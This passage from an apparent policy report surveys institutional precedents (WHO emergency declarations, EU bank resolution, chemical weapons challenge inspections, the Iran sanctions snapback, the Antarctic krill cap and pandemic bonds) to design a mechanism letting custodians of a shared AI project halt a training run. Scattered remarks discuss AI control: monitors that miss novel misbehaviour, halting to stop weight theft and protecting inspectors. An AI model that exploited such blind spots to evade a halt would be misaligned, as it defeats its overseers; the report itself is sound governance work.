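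These explanations may apply to different months. Honigsbaum's account fits March and April, when the outbreak still looked like earlier ones that had died out in remote villages. By June and July, staff had plenty of evidence that this one was different, so reluctance to offend governments or to raise another false alarm seems more likely. If fear of another false alarm did contribute to the delay, an unnecessary halt to an AI training run would waste computing time and also make the person with the authority slower to use it again.

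The Harvard–LSHTM panel wanted to move the power to declare an emergency from the Director-General to a standing committee protected from political pressure. Governments have not made this change. A committee might resist pressure better than an official who depends on governments for money and re-election, but its members can also fail to agree, as happened in the next emergency.

### COVID-19 and mpox: when the experts disagree

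The WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Its 15-member Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January and again on 30 January, according to *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (Jee, 2020), written by a committee member. At the first meeting, the committee split about evenly on whether to declare an emergency. Several members thought it was too early because there were few cases outside China, and they also disliked having to choose between a full emergency and nothing.

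Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, Director-General since 2017, could have declared an emergency anyway, but waited. He travelled to Beijing, reconvened the committee and declared one on 30 January. In that week, confirmed cases rose from under 600 to more than 7,800, partly because testing increased. The virus also began to spread from person to person in several other countries.

The week's delay in declaring the emergency probably did less harm than the slow response afterwards. An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 thought the WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January, but it also found that most governments did little during February, when the declaration was already in force.

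Tedros acted differently over mpox, a disease related to smallpox, and became the first Director-General to declare an emergency without the committee's backing. The United Kingdom reported a case on 7 May 2022, and others soon appeared in many countries where the disease was not normally found. The committee first met in June and advised against declaring an emergency. In July, nine members were still against it and six in favour. Opponents pointed to the small number of deaths and to the stigma a declaration might bring on men who have sex with men, who accounted for almost all the cases. Tedros declared the emergency on 23 July, when there were more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries and territories.

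The WHO Director-General declared a second mpox emergency in August 2024, a day after Africa's disease-control agency declared a continental one, as *Dealing with mpox in southeast Asia* notes.

### The 2026 declaration

The fastest use of the power since 2009 came in May 2026. The WHO received an alert on 5 May about an unknown illness in Ituri, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where four health workers had died within four days. The first known patient had fallen ill on 24 April. WHO (2026) reports that a local laboratory tested 20 samples for Ebola and all were negative. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus that the standard test can't detect. A national laboratory in Kinshasa identified it on 15 May, and Uganda confirmed an imported case the same day.

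Tedros declared the emergency early on Sunday 17 May (the bulletin gives the date as 16 May), before any committee had met. He told reporters that no Director-General had done this before and that he had done it because urgent action was needed (WHO, 2026). The Regulations have allowed it since they took effect in 2007. If the Director-General and the affected countries agree that there is an emergency, the committee needs to advise only on what countries should do about it, according to WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). If either government had refused to agree, Tedros would have had to spend up to 48 hours on consultation and then convene the committee.

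The committee met on 19 May and agreed with the Director-General, who issued formal recommendations on 22 May, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Recognition took ten of the twelve days after the alert. An AI project could have a similar problem if its monitors tested only for kinds of misbehaviour their designers had seen before.

The quick declaration did not contain the disease. The two countries had 534 confirmed cases by 6 June, according to WHO (2026). Global Issues' *Taking the world's temperature* (2026) reported that Ebola was still spreading in the Congo in early July.

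### Why governments let one official decide

An emergency declaration lets the Director-General issue temporary recommendations, which the amended Regulations define as "non-binding advice". Many governments ignore the advice when they are frightened. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, many governments imposed travel restrictions that went beyond WHO recommendations and had no scientific justification, according to Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015). These restrictions breached the Regulations, but the WHO could not punish the governments that imposed them.

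Governments probably would not have given the WHO Director-General so much discretion to declare an emergency if the declaration could close their airports. A halt officer for an AI project would need the power to stop computers, so the WHO example is weak evidence that states would accept one.

The way the recommendations end is a more useful model. They expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them, for up to three months at a time, and they can't last beyond the second annual World Health Assembly after the declaration. Governments that dislike a measure therefore don't have to assemble a majority to repeal it.

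Amendments in force since 19 September 2025 add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely and threatens to overwhelm health systems. Tedros decided that the 2026 outbreak did not meet this definition. Governments rejected a proposal for a lower level, an "early action alert", although it might have given the committee a middle option in January 2020.

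The amendments took effect through a kind of silence procedure, which binds every country that doesn't reject them within ten months of notification. A country that rejects them exempts only itself. Eleven countries rejected the 2024 amendments, including four of the nine founders in Forethought's design. Canada, Germany and the Netherlands needed their parliaments' approval first, while the United States objected mainly on grounds of sovereignty. Individual exemptions are tolerable in health rules but would defeat a halt, because a custodian that exempted itself could go on training.

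### Selling a bank overnight

The Single Resolution Board is an EU agency that deals with failing banks in the countries that use the euro. Governments created it after the financial crisis, during which they had spent weekends improvising rescues with public money. Speed matters because depositors withdraw their money when they hear that a bank is in trouble, which makes the bank fail faster.

Banco Popular, Spain's sixth-largest bank, admitted errors in its accounts in April 2017, and customers began to leave. On Tuesday 6 June, its directors told the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises large banks, that they expected Banco Popular to fail. The ECB found the same day that the bank would soon be unable to pay its debts (European Central Bank, *ECB determined Banco Popular Español S.A. was failing or likely to fail*, 2017), and it informed the Board.

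During the night, the Spanish resolution authority, FROB, received a single bid, from the rival bank Santander. The Board adopted a resolution scheme, the legal order for dealing with a failed bank. It wrote off the existing shares and the riskiest bonds, converted other bonds into new shares and sold those to Santander for one euro. The European Commission endorsed the scheme on 7 June (*Commission Decision (EU) 2017/1246 of 7 June 2017 endorsing the resolution scheme*, 2017), and FROB (2017) carried out the sale. A Swiss business site's copy of the announcement by the Single Resolution Board (2017) is timestamped 8:05 that morning. Branches opened as usual, and no depositor lost money.

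The whole sequence took about 32 hours, even counting from midnight at the start of 6 June. In that time an EU supervisor, an EU agency, the Commission and a national authority each acted. This was much faster than any council of governments described so far has made and carried out a binding decision.

### The work done beforehand

The night of 6 June went smoothly because much of the preparation was already done. The Board had adopted a plan for Banco Popular's failure in December 2016. In May 2017 it hired the accountants Deloitte to value the bank, and on 3 June it told FROB to look for a buyer. By the time the ECB made its finding, FROB had approached five banks, and the Board had draft documents ready.

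The plan was partly wrong because it assumed that the Board would keep the bank going by converting its debts into shares. This would not have produced cash quickly enough to stop the run on deposits, so the Board sold the bank instead. Planning still helped because the Board already knew the bank's structure and its own legal options. Similar planning could help AI custodians carry out a halt even if they fail to predict its cause.

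The Board also acted on very uncertain numbers. Deloitte's provisional valuation of the bank ranged from plus €1.3 billion to minus €8.2 billion, with a best estimate of minus €2 billion. EU law allows a provisional valuation in urgent cases but requires a later check on whether shareholders and creditors would have done better in ordinary insolvency. After that check, the Board decided in 2020 that it owed them no compensation. A rule for halting training runs could likewise allow action on weaker evidence if it required a proper examination of that evidence afterwards.

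Sometimes the Board first freezes a bank's payments to give itself time to act. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, customers rushed to withdraw money from Sberbank Europe, the Austrian-based arm of a Russian state bank. The Board froze most payments by Sberbank Europe and its Croatian and Slovenian subsidiaries until the end of 1 March, and used the time to find buyers for the two subsidiaries. The freeze was set to end after about two days, whatever the Board did.

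### Who can object, and for how long

National authorities sit on the Board when it deals with a bank from their country, and the members first try to reach consensus. If they fail by the chair's deadline, the chair and the Board's other full-time members decide by simple majority. A government therefore can't protect its bank by refusing to agree. If a national authority doesn't carry out the decision, the Board can give orders to the bank directly.

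Once the Board sends its scheme to the Commission, the Commission has 24 hours to endorse it or object to its discretionary parts, such as the choice between a sale and a conversion of debts. Within the first 12 hours, the Commission may also ask the Council of the EU, where the member governments sit, to object because the scheme isn't in the public interest. The Council can do so by simple majority before the 24 hours are up. If the Commission or the Council asks for changes, the Board has eight hours to make them.

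For the Council this is a silence procedure, meaning that the governments don't have to act for the scheme to go ahead. They can object only if the Commission proposes it. The Commission does have to act, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that a scheme has no binding effect until the Commission endorses it. The Commission endorsed the Banco Popular scheme within hours. One of its representatives attends the Board's meetings as an observer, so it had been able to follow the case before the papers arrived.

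### The limit in EU law

This arrangement is complicated because of a 1958 court ruling on a scrap metal subsidy. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private-law bodies in Brussels run a scheme that charged steelmakers a levy to subsidise imported scrap. An Italian company, Meroni, challenged its bill. The Court ruled that an EU institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers that a court can review, but not a wide discretion that amounts to making policy, because that would give the choices to people whom the treaties had not made responsible for them.

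Lawyers call this the Meroni doctrine. The Court relaxed it somewhat in 2014 by letting an EU agency ban certain kinds of short selling (bets that a share price will fall), because the law set precise conditions for a ban. Choosing how to break up a bank still involves a good deal of discretion, so legislators gave the final say to the Commission and the Council.

Custodians who wrote a new treaty outside EU law would not have to follow Meroni, but their parliaments and courts could similarly object to giving an official open-ended power to halt a multibillion-dollar project. Limiting the power to narrow conditions and requiring quick confirmation by a body accountable to the members would help address that objection.

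Shareholders and bondholders sued over the sale, but the courts ruled only years later. In 2022 the EU's General Court rejected the leading cases, finding that the Board and the Commission had acted lawfully. In the 2024 ruling, seven years after the sale, the Court of Justice held that the act to challenge was the Commission's endorsement, so shareholders who had sued only the Board had sued the wrong body. No court suspended the sale in the meantime, so the right to sue did not slow the decision.

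A bank is also an easier target than a government. The Board takes over private companies, and most governments are glad to avoid paying for a rescue. A halt would apply to a project that the custodians own and may regard as vital to their security. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer parallel, because it gives an international body emergency powers over states' own military sites.

### Chemical inspections that nobody has requested

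In ordinary diplomacy, a text under a silence procedure is adopted unless a member objects before a deadline. This saves the time of a meeting but gives every member a veto. The UN General Assembly began using this method in March 2020, when the pandemic prevented it from meeting. Its president circulated a text and gave members at least 72 hours to object. That June, six countries, including India and the United States, objected to a declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary because one phrase resembled a slogan of the Chinese leadership.

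The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, makes it much harder for objections to succeed. Any member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three quarters of the Executive Council's 41 members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. That takes 31 votes, however many members abstain, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part.

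Under the Convention's rule, the absence of 11 Council members guarantees that an inspection goes ahead, but the same absences could block it if approval needed three quarters of the Council.

The rest of the procedure is slower. The accused country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border. It may then cover up sensitive equipment and negotiate over the area they can enter, but it must give them access within the requested area no later than 108 hours after they arrive. Governments accepted this in 1993 for military bases and private factories, although they knew they could not rely on a friendly majority to protect them from an inspection.

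No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, even though governments have publicly accused Syria and Russia, both members, of using or keeping chemical weapons. An accuser would have to reveal some of its intelligence and would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing. It might also invite a request against itself. Governments have preferred consultations, or investigations with a less confrontational name. Supporters can argue that the procedure deters cheating just by existing, and it may, but there is little evidence either way because it has never been used.

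The voting rule is an encouraging precedent for a halt, although the record is discouraging. The drafters made it almost impossible for the accused and its allies to block an inspection in time, but did much less to make requesting one less politically difficult. A custodian who had to accuse a partner by name before a run could stop would face the same difficulty.

### The Emergency Platform

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an Emergency Platform in 2021 and set out the details in March 2023. He asked the General Assembly for standing authority to convene it automatically after a "complex global shock", meaning a crisis with severe effects across many countries and sectors. His examples included a pandemic, a major cyberattack and an event in outer space. The platform would bring governments, international agencies, companies and others together for a limited period and ask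 them for specific commitments. It would not be a new permanent body and could not give orders.

Even so, governments refused. Some worried that the Secretary-General would decide for himself what counted as a shock and use the platform to intervene in matters that belonged to states or the Security Council. The Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, recognises the need for a more coherent response to such shocks and the Secretary-General's role in convening governments. But it grants him no standing authority and instead asks him to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response "within existing authorities" and in consultation with member states.

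The WHO's Director-General has a similarly weak power, and governments have let successive holders keep it, so weakness alone doesn't make delegation acceptable. The scope of the trigger probably mattered more. The Health Regulations list criteria for an emergency and cover only health, whereas Guterres wanted authority over crises that nobody could list in advance. Custodians of an AI project would delegate a much stronger power than he asked for, but only over a single project whose dangers they could at least try to define.

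## The Iran sanctions snapback: a trigger that one party could pull

Nine years before governments turned down the Emergency Platform, the Security Council agreed to a much stronger mechanism, though only for Iran's nuclear programme. Under Resolution 2231, a single party to the Iran nuclear deal could start a thirty-day countdown, after which UN sanctions on Iran would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Diplomats call this "snapback".

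### How to promise that sanctions would return

Iran concluded the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, on 14 July 2015 with the Council's five permanent members, Germany and the EU. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and in return the Council would lift the sanctions it had imposed in six resolutions between 2006 and 2010.

The negotiators had to decide how sanctions could be restored if Iran broke its promises. This would ordinarily take a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto, so Western governments risked giving up their main means of pressure for good. But Russia and China were unlikely to accept a rule that let a majority overrule them. The negotiators kept the veto but had the Council vote, after a complaint, on whether to continue the relief from sanctions, so a veto would end the relief.

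| What happens in the Council | Ordinary vote on new sanctions | Snapback vote on continuing relief |
|---|---|---|
| One permanent member votes no | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| Only eight of the 15 members vote yes | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| Nobody holds a vote | No sanctions | Sanctions return |

The United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) contains the full text of the resolution. A "participant State" starts the process by notifying the Council of an issue that it believes to be "significant non-performance" of the deal, which it does not have to prove. Council members then have ten days to submit a draft resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If none does, the Council's president must submit one, and the Council must vote within thirty days of the notice. Unless the Council adopts the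 draft, all the old sanctions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

The countdown can be stopped before the deadline in two ways. The country that gave notice can tell the Council that Iran has resolved the issue, or the Council can "decide otherwise" in another resolution, which any permanent member can veto. Germany, which has no permanent seat, could start the countdown, but to make sure it finished, it needed a permanent member's veto or at least seven members who would not vote to keep the sanctions relief.

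Russia and China got some protection in return. The resolution would expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's formal adoption, unless the sanctions had returned by then. Another clause provides that the deal sets no precedent for other countries. Russia's ambassador told the Council in 2015 that there were "reliable filters" for disagreements, probably meaning the deal's own procedure for settling disputes. But the resolution only "encourages" the parties to use that procedure, and the ambiguity caused trouble in 2025.

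### 2020: the United States tries after leaving

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, in a memorandum whose title began "Ceasing U.S. Participation". On 20 August 2020, after the Council refused to extend an arms embargo on Iran, his government gave notice of significant non-performance by Iran and claimed that the thirty days had begun.

The United States based its case on the wording of Resolution 2231, which names it as one of the "participants". In a letter circulated at the United Nations (2020), the American government argued that this gave it a "fixed right" to start a snapback. It also argued that its withdrawal had affected only a non-binding political arrangement and could not change a binding resolution.

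Thirteen of the other 14 members, including Britain and France, rejected this within about a day. In their view, the United States was no longer a participant because it had announced that it had stopped taking part. Both readings are possible because the drafters named the participants without providing for one of them to leave. A literal reading might well favor the United States, but it would be strange to let a country leave a deal and keep the power to end it for everyone else.

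The resolution named no court or official to settle the question. Indonesia, which held the Council's presidency, announced that it could take no further action because the members disagreed, so nobody put a draft to the vote. Under the resolution's terms, the sanctions would still return if the Council adopted nothing, and the United States declared on 19 September that they had returned. Secretary-General Guterres replied that he could not act while it was uncertain whether the process had started, and almost every other government carried on as before. In February 2021 the Biden administration withdrew the claim.

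### 2025: three European governments give notice

France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had never left the deal, gave notice on 28 August 2025, as The Algemeiner's *UN Security Council Decides Not to Lift Iran Sanctions* (2025) reported. That was 51 days before Resolution 2231 was due to expire, and the thirty days would end before Russia took over the Council's presidency in October.

No other member submitted a draft to continue the relief, so South Korea, the president for September, submitted one. On 19 September, the 22nd day, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). The draft needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even if no country had a veto.

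The Europeans used the countdown to bargain. They offered to extend the resolution if Iran cooperated with inspectors again, addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Iran had signed an agreement with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September, but France still wanted it to disclose where its enriched uranium was and to resume cooperation in practice. On 26 September, the 29th day, Russia and China proposed a six-month extension, until 18 April 2026. The proposal failed by four votes to nine with two abstentions, and every member voted as it had a week earlier (United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025)).

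The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September (midnight GMT). Daily Excelsior's *UN Security Council votes against lifting Iran ‘snapback’ sanctions ahead of deadline* lists an arms embargo, asset freezes, travel bans, and restrictions on missile development and nuclear technology among them.

### The dispute over the notice

Russia told the Council on 26 September, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." Iran's foreign minister called any attempt to revive the sanctions "null and void". Russia, Iran and China have since relied on three arguments.

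One argument was that the three European governments had broken the deal themselves and so had lost the right to enforce it. Iran was still making this argument in September 2026, according to Tehran Times' *China, Russia reject pressure on Iran as nuclear dispute returns to UNSC*. It resembles the Europeans' argument against the United States in 2020, but goes further by disqualifying a country that is still in the deal because another party accuses it of a violation. Parties to a failing agreement usually accuse each other, so a trigger with this condition would rarely work.

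The second is about procedure. A letter circulated at the United Nations (2025) argued that a complaint had to start with a referral under the deal. The Europeans had opened the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020, but the two sides disagreed over whether they had completed it. Britain replied that the resolution required only a notification from a participant. The resolution's text supports Britain, because it attaches no such condition to the notification.

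The third argument is that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, which ended the old sanctions. But under the resolution's terms, the expiry does not apply if the sanctions have already returned, so this argument succeeds only if the notice was invalid for some other reason. Each side's position is consistent given its view of the notice, and still nobody has the authority to rule on whether the notice was valid.

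### What happened to the sanctions in 2026

The EU and the United Kingdom reimposed their own versions of the sanctions on 29 September 2025. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*, all the UN measures returned automatically. Most Council members take the same view, but Russia and China have kept the bodies that would supervise the sanctions from working.

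The returning resolutions revived a sanctions committee and a panel of experts to investigate breaches. The committee has been unable to meet because the Council could not agree on a chair (Tehran Times' *End of the ‘unipolar order’* (2026)). Pakistan's delegate complained in March that the dispute was also holding up the chairs of the Council's other committees. In April, China and Russia rejected eight candidates for the panel, according to diplomats cited in The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). On 17 September the two vetoed an American draft that would have extended the panel's mandate for a year. Eleven members voted in favour, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The panel had never had any members, and its mandate was due to run out on 26 September (Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious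 session* (2026)).

Under snapback, no country could veto the return of sanctions, but renewing the panel required an ordinary resolution, which permanent members could veto. Russia and China could not veto the Council's agenda, and they lost votes on it by 11 to 2 in March and September, and again on 27 October (News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026)).

It is hard to establish how well countries have applied the sanctions, partly because the panel was supposed to find out. In September 2026, Britain insisted that the sanctions bind every UN member and accused Russia of helping Iran to evade them. The United States has since proposed a new multilateral body to monitor them (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 1 October 2026). A possible model is the team that a group of countries set up after Russia ended UN monitoring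 of the North Korea sanctions in 2024 (Business Standard, *Russia, China veto US proposal to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions*, 2026). Such a team could publish evidence, but it would have no power over countries that considered the sanctions void.

### Snapback as a model for a halt

In 2025 snapback achieved its designers' main aim, since two permanent members opposed the sanctions but could not stop them from returning. The process ended on the day set ten years before. Few of the other intergovernmental arrangements described so far have imposed a binding measure against a great power's wishes. Custodians of a shared AI project could write the same rule, so that a training run stops after one of them gives notice unless they vote to continue it.

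The drawback is that one party can act alone (*s* = 1 in the earlier notation). Lifting the restored sanctions also takes an ordinary resolution, which a permanent member can veto, so France, Britain or the United States could keep them in place for as long as it liked. If the AI project copied this part too, a custodian with a veto could stop the run and block its restart indefinitely, which would give it a veto over the whole project.

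The European record gives some reason to think that a country would not use such a power lightly. By France's account, Iran had been abandoning its commitments since 2019, yet the three governments waited until the mechanism was about to expire. They had good reason to wait. A snapback restored every sanction at once and could in practice happen only once, and Iran had stated in 2015 that it would treat one as grounds to stop complying with the deal. Threatening a snapback was therefore more useful to them than triggering one. A custodian who expected a halt to break up the project would hesitate too, perhaps while a model was doing damage. A smaller measure that custodians could use repeatedly, such as a pause of a few hours, would be easier to order in time.

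Resolution 2231 requires notice from only one participant, but the support of other governments also mattered. In 2020 most of the Council rejected the American notice, and the UN did not restore the sanctions. In 2025 a majority accepted a new notice, and the UN treated the sanctions as restored. These are only two cases, and the American claim was weaker in law. But where governments have to carry out a measure themselves, a trigger that one party is entitled to pull may still need majority support to work.

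### What a 24-hour version would need

Thirty days suited a dispute over uranium enrichment and gave diplomats time to look for a settlement. If the same timetable were compressed into 24 hours, the ten days for submitting a draft resolution would become eight hours, and the vote of 19 September would fall in the eighteenth hour. The Council's same-day votes on Korea and Kuwait suggest that governments could meet that schedule. A 24-hour countdown could interrupt a theft of the model's weights over a connection with capped bandwidth, but it would be too slow to interrupt one over a fast connection. The notice itself would therefore have to stop the run, and the custodians would use the 24 hours to decide whether to restart it.

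Such a short countdown leaves no time to argue about who may give notice, so the treaty would have to list the countries that hold the right and specify when each loses it. The simplest rule is that a custodian keeps the right until its formal withdrawal takes effect, whatever the others accuse it of. This rule would have settled the American claim in 2020 and the main objection to the European notice in 2025.

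Someone must also be able to reject an invalid notice within an hour or two. This arbiter could be a small panel of judges or a registrar on duty. The arbiter should check only whether the notice comes from a country on the list and identifies a run that the treaty covers, and the custodians should decide by vote whether the danger is real. The halt should go ahead while the arbiter deliberates, since otherwise any custodian could delay it by raising an objection. An occasional invalid halt would then waste a few hours of computing.

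The voting rule also has to be chosen carefully, because in Forethought's design the United States has enough votes to cancel the countdown alone. It could override any other founder's notice, but the other founders could not override a notice from the United States. If continuing training required a two-thirds vote, the United States could no longer override the others alone, but it could still keep any halt in force.

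Carrying out the order is the hardest part to copy from the Iran case, because UN sanctions work only through each country's own banks, ports and customs officers. Russia and China could decline to apply the snapback without defeating it in law. A custodian that considered a notice void could likewise keep its own data centre running, with a full copy of the weights inside. So the order would have to go directly to the project's operator, whose staff or equipment at every site could carry it out without the host government's help. The host could still send in police to reverse it.

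The custodians would also need to protect the inspectors who check that the run has stopped. Russia and China disabled the Iran panel by refusing its candidates and then vetoing its renewal. If the project had its inspectors in place before training began and kept them there until successors arrived, a custodian who objected to a halt could not leave the posts vacant by withholding consent.

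## The Antarctic krill limit and the pandemic bonds: numbers written into rules

Snapback didn't need a majority, but a government still had to give notice. A rule can remove that step too if the measure takes effect automatically when a number is reached. The Antarctic krill fishery closes once the season's catch reaches 620,000 tonnes, without any government having to ask. It has closed this way twice, roughly on time. The World Bank's pandemic bonds were supposed to release money for poor countries once an outbreak's deaths, spread and growth passed set values. They paid out once, three and a half months into the COVID-19 outbreak, and paid nothing for an Ebola outbreak that killed more than 2,000 people.

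### A cap that one member can protect

Krill are small, shrimp-like animals that whales, penguins and seals eat. Companies catch them to make fish feed, pet food and omega-3 supplements. The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) regulates the catch. Its 27 members (26 countries and the EU) decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. In October 2026 China and Russia again blocked a marine reserve off the Antarctic Peninsula, according to UA.News' *CCAMLR fails to agree on marine protected areas and krill rules* (2026).

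The figure of 620,000 tonnes dates from 1991. CCAMLR's *Fishery Report 2025* (2026) explains that it is the sum of the largest catches fleets had ever taken in each part of Area 48, the Atlantic sector where nearly all krill fishing happens. At the time, the Commission allowed a total of 1.5 million tonnes a year but wanted separate limits for smaller areas once the catch passed 620,000. Scientists have since revised their estimates of the stock, and the overall limit is now 5.61 million tonnes. The fleet can't use most of it, because CCAMLR's *Conservation Measure 51-01* (2024) caps the catch at the "trigger level" of 620,000 tonnes until members agree how to divide the overall limit among smaller areas.

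The consensus rule therefore makes the cap hard to change. In 2025, Norway proposed raising it to nearly 1.2 million tonnes, according to Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025). Not everyone agreed, so the cap stayed the same. A second attempt to raise it failed in 2026.

Unlike the cap on the total catch, a companion rule expired unless members renewed it. From 2009, this rule, Conservation Measure 51-07, allowed the fleet to take no more than a quarter of the 620,000 tonnes (155,000) from Subarea 48.1, around the Antarctic Peninsula, and set separate limits for the other three subareas. In 2024 a single member refused to renew it, according to Australian and American statements in CCAMLR's *Report of the Forty-fourth Meeting of the Commission* (2025). *Antarctica's krill fishery shut down after record catch triggers early closure*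 (Goodman, 2025) reports that members also failed to agree on a new plan that would have spread out the fishing and created a reserve. A single refusal could therefore end the rule on where to fish, though not the cap on the total. Similarly, if an AI halt expired unless every custodian agreed to extend it, any one of them could end it by refusing.

### From the trawler to the closing notice

CCAMLR's *Conservation Measure 23-01* (2024) divides each month into six reporting periods, the first five of which are five days long. Within two days of the end of each period, every government with vessels in the fishery must report their catch to the Secretariat in Hobart, even if they caught nothing. A government may also let its vessels report directly. Krill vessels once reported monthly until the catch neared a limit, but *Conservation Measure 23-06* (2022) puts them on the five-day system.

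The Executive Secretary, who heads the Secretariat, adds up the reports and fits a straight line to recent daily catches to estimate when the fleet will reach the limit. If that date is no more than five days after the reports arrived, the Executive Secretary announces that the fishery will close on that date. The procedure gives members no opportunity to vote or object.

Suppose the fleet has caught 605,000 tonnes by the end of the 20th and is taking 3,000 tonnes a day. At that rate it will reach the limit on the 25th. The reports arrive on the 22nd, and the Executive Secretary announces a closure for the 25th. Without a forecast, the Secretariat would not learn until the 27th that the fleet had reached the limit, and by then the vessels could have caught another 6,000 tonnes.

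The fishery first closed under this rule on 1 August 2025, four months before the season was due to end. Reports for the last days of July were not due until 2 August, so the Executive Secretary probably relied on data up to 25 July. The final catch was 624,918 tonnes, about 4,900 tonnes or 0.8% over the limit. The fleet was taking about 3,300 tonnes a day that month, so the overshoot was about a day and a half of fishing. The CCAMLR fishery report, published in March 2026, misprints the date of the 2025 closure as 1 August 2026. The second closure was on 12 August 2026, according to The Fish Site's *Antarctic krill fishery closes for 2026* (2026).

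The catch count relies on reports from the vessels themselves, which estimate the live weight of the krill from whatever part of the catch they measure. A vessel that sends no report gets a reminder and can fish for another ten days before the Executive Secretary closes the fishery to it. At the July 2025 rate, an average vessel could catch about 2,700 tonnes in that time. After the closure, the vessel's own government has to order it to stop. At the 2025 meeting, the EU called for observers on krill vessels, satellite tracking in almost real time and inspections of all landings. Even so, 12 vessels from five countries are fairly easy to keep track of, and China told the meeting that all of them had complied with the cap.

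### The right total in the wrong place

Conservation groups accept that the cap limits the total catch but object that it does little for the animals that eat krill. ASOC, a coalition of these groups, argues in *Krill fishing in the Southern Ocean is breaking records and raising alarm* (2025) that the problem has never been the size of the whole krill stock. Penguins with chicks can't follow the krill across the ocean. Philip Trathan, a former British delegate to CCAMLR, said in Inside Climate News' *Record Krill Catch Prompts Early End to Fishing Season in Antarctica* that several species usually look for food within 25 miles of their colonies. A trawler that removes the krill near a colony can harm the birds even if krill are plentiful elsewhere.

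After the rule on where to fish lapsed, the catch in Subarea 48.1 rose from about 165,000 tonnes in 2024 to 359,000 in 2025, more than twice what the rule had allowed. CCAMLR's Scientific Committee advised that, with the catch this concentrated, the cap alone was "not precautionary" and members urgently needed to spread the catch again. Chile reported that its companies had left the subarea voluntarily when the catch there reached the old limit. An industry association had also promised to keep to the old distribution, but some CCAMLR members complained that this had not happened.

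China replied that fishing fleets always gather where the fish are, and that nobody had shown any harm from it. The cap is also less than 1% of the krill stock, which is estimated at 63 million tonnes. According to The Fish Site, the fleet worked across about 1,000 km in 2026 and took nearly 90% of its Peninsula catch after 1 April, outside the penguins' breeding season. These are reasonable points, but the lack of proven harm is weak evidence of safety. Trathan told Inside Climate News that CCAMLR has no system for monitoring baleen whales or fish, which probably eat the most krill.

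The members could not agree on a replacement in October 2025. They failed again a year later (Heilprin, 2026, *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*). The season that begins in December 2026 will therefore be the third with a cap on the total catch but no rule on where the fleet may take it.

### Money waiting for a pandemic

The World Bank designed its pandemic bonds after the slow response to Ebola in 2014. *Pandemic bonds* (2021), a blog post by the UK's Government Actuary's Department, explains how they worked. In 2017 investors lent the Bank $320 million for three years at high interest. If no pandemic met the conditions in that time, they got their money back. If one did, they lost some or all of it, and the Bank passed what they lost on to the affected poor countries. Insurance contracts called swaps added $105 million, and donor governments helped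 pay for the cover.

The appeal was speed, since nobody would have to persuade donors during an outbreak. The Bank estimated that such a facility could have released about $100 million by July 2014, according to Euromoney's *Saving the world, one bond at a time*. The WHO's Director-General didn't declare an emergency until 8 August.

For a coronavirus, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists these conditions, all of which had to hold at once:

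- at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began;
- there were at least 250 cases;
- at least 250 people had died in countries eligible to borrow from the Bank;
- more than one country had at least 20 deaths;
- laboratories had confirmed more than 20% of the cases;
- the number of cases in the eligible countries was growing exponentially.

A private risk-modelling company, AIR Worldwide, checked the conditions against WHO data. Its findings were final and bound both the Bank and the investors.

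### No payout for Ebola, a late one for COVID-19

The bonds covered Ebola, which broke out in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo in August 2018. The outbreak lasted until June 2020 and killed more than 2,200 people, about nine times the 250 deaths the terms required. But the terms also required at least 20 deaths in a second country. Uganda, the only other country the virus reached, had four cases, so the bonds paid nothing. The condition suited bonds meant to insure against epidemics that cross borders, but it also made Congo less likely to get any money if its neighbours contained the disease well.

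The Bank did send money from a separate "cash window", which donors had funded directly. A committee in which Australia, Germany and Japan held the votes could release this money at its discretion. It approved $11.4 million for an earlier Congolese outbreak in 2018 and $50 million for this one in 2019. The cash arrived within days of approval. This small group could use its judgement to help in a case that the numerical rule excluded.

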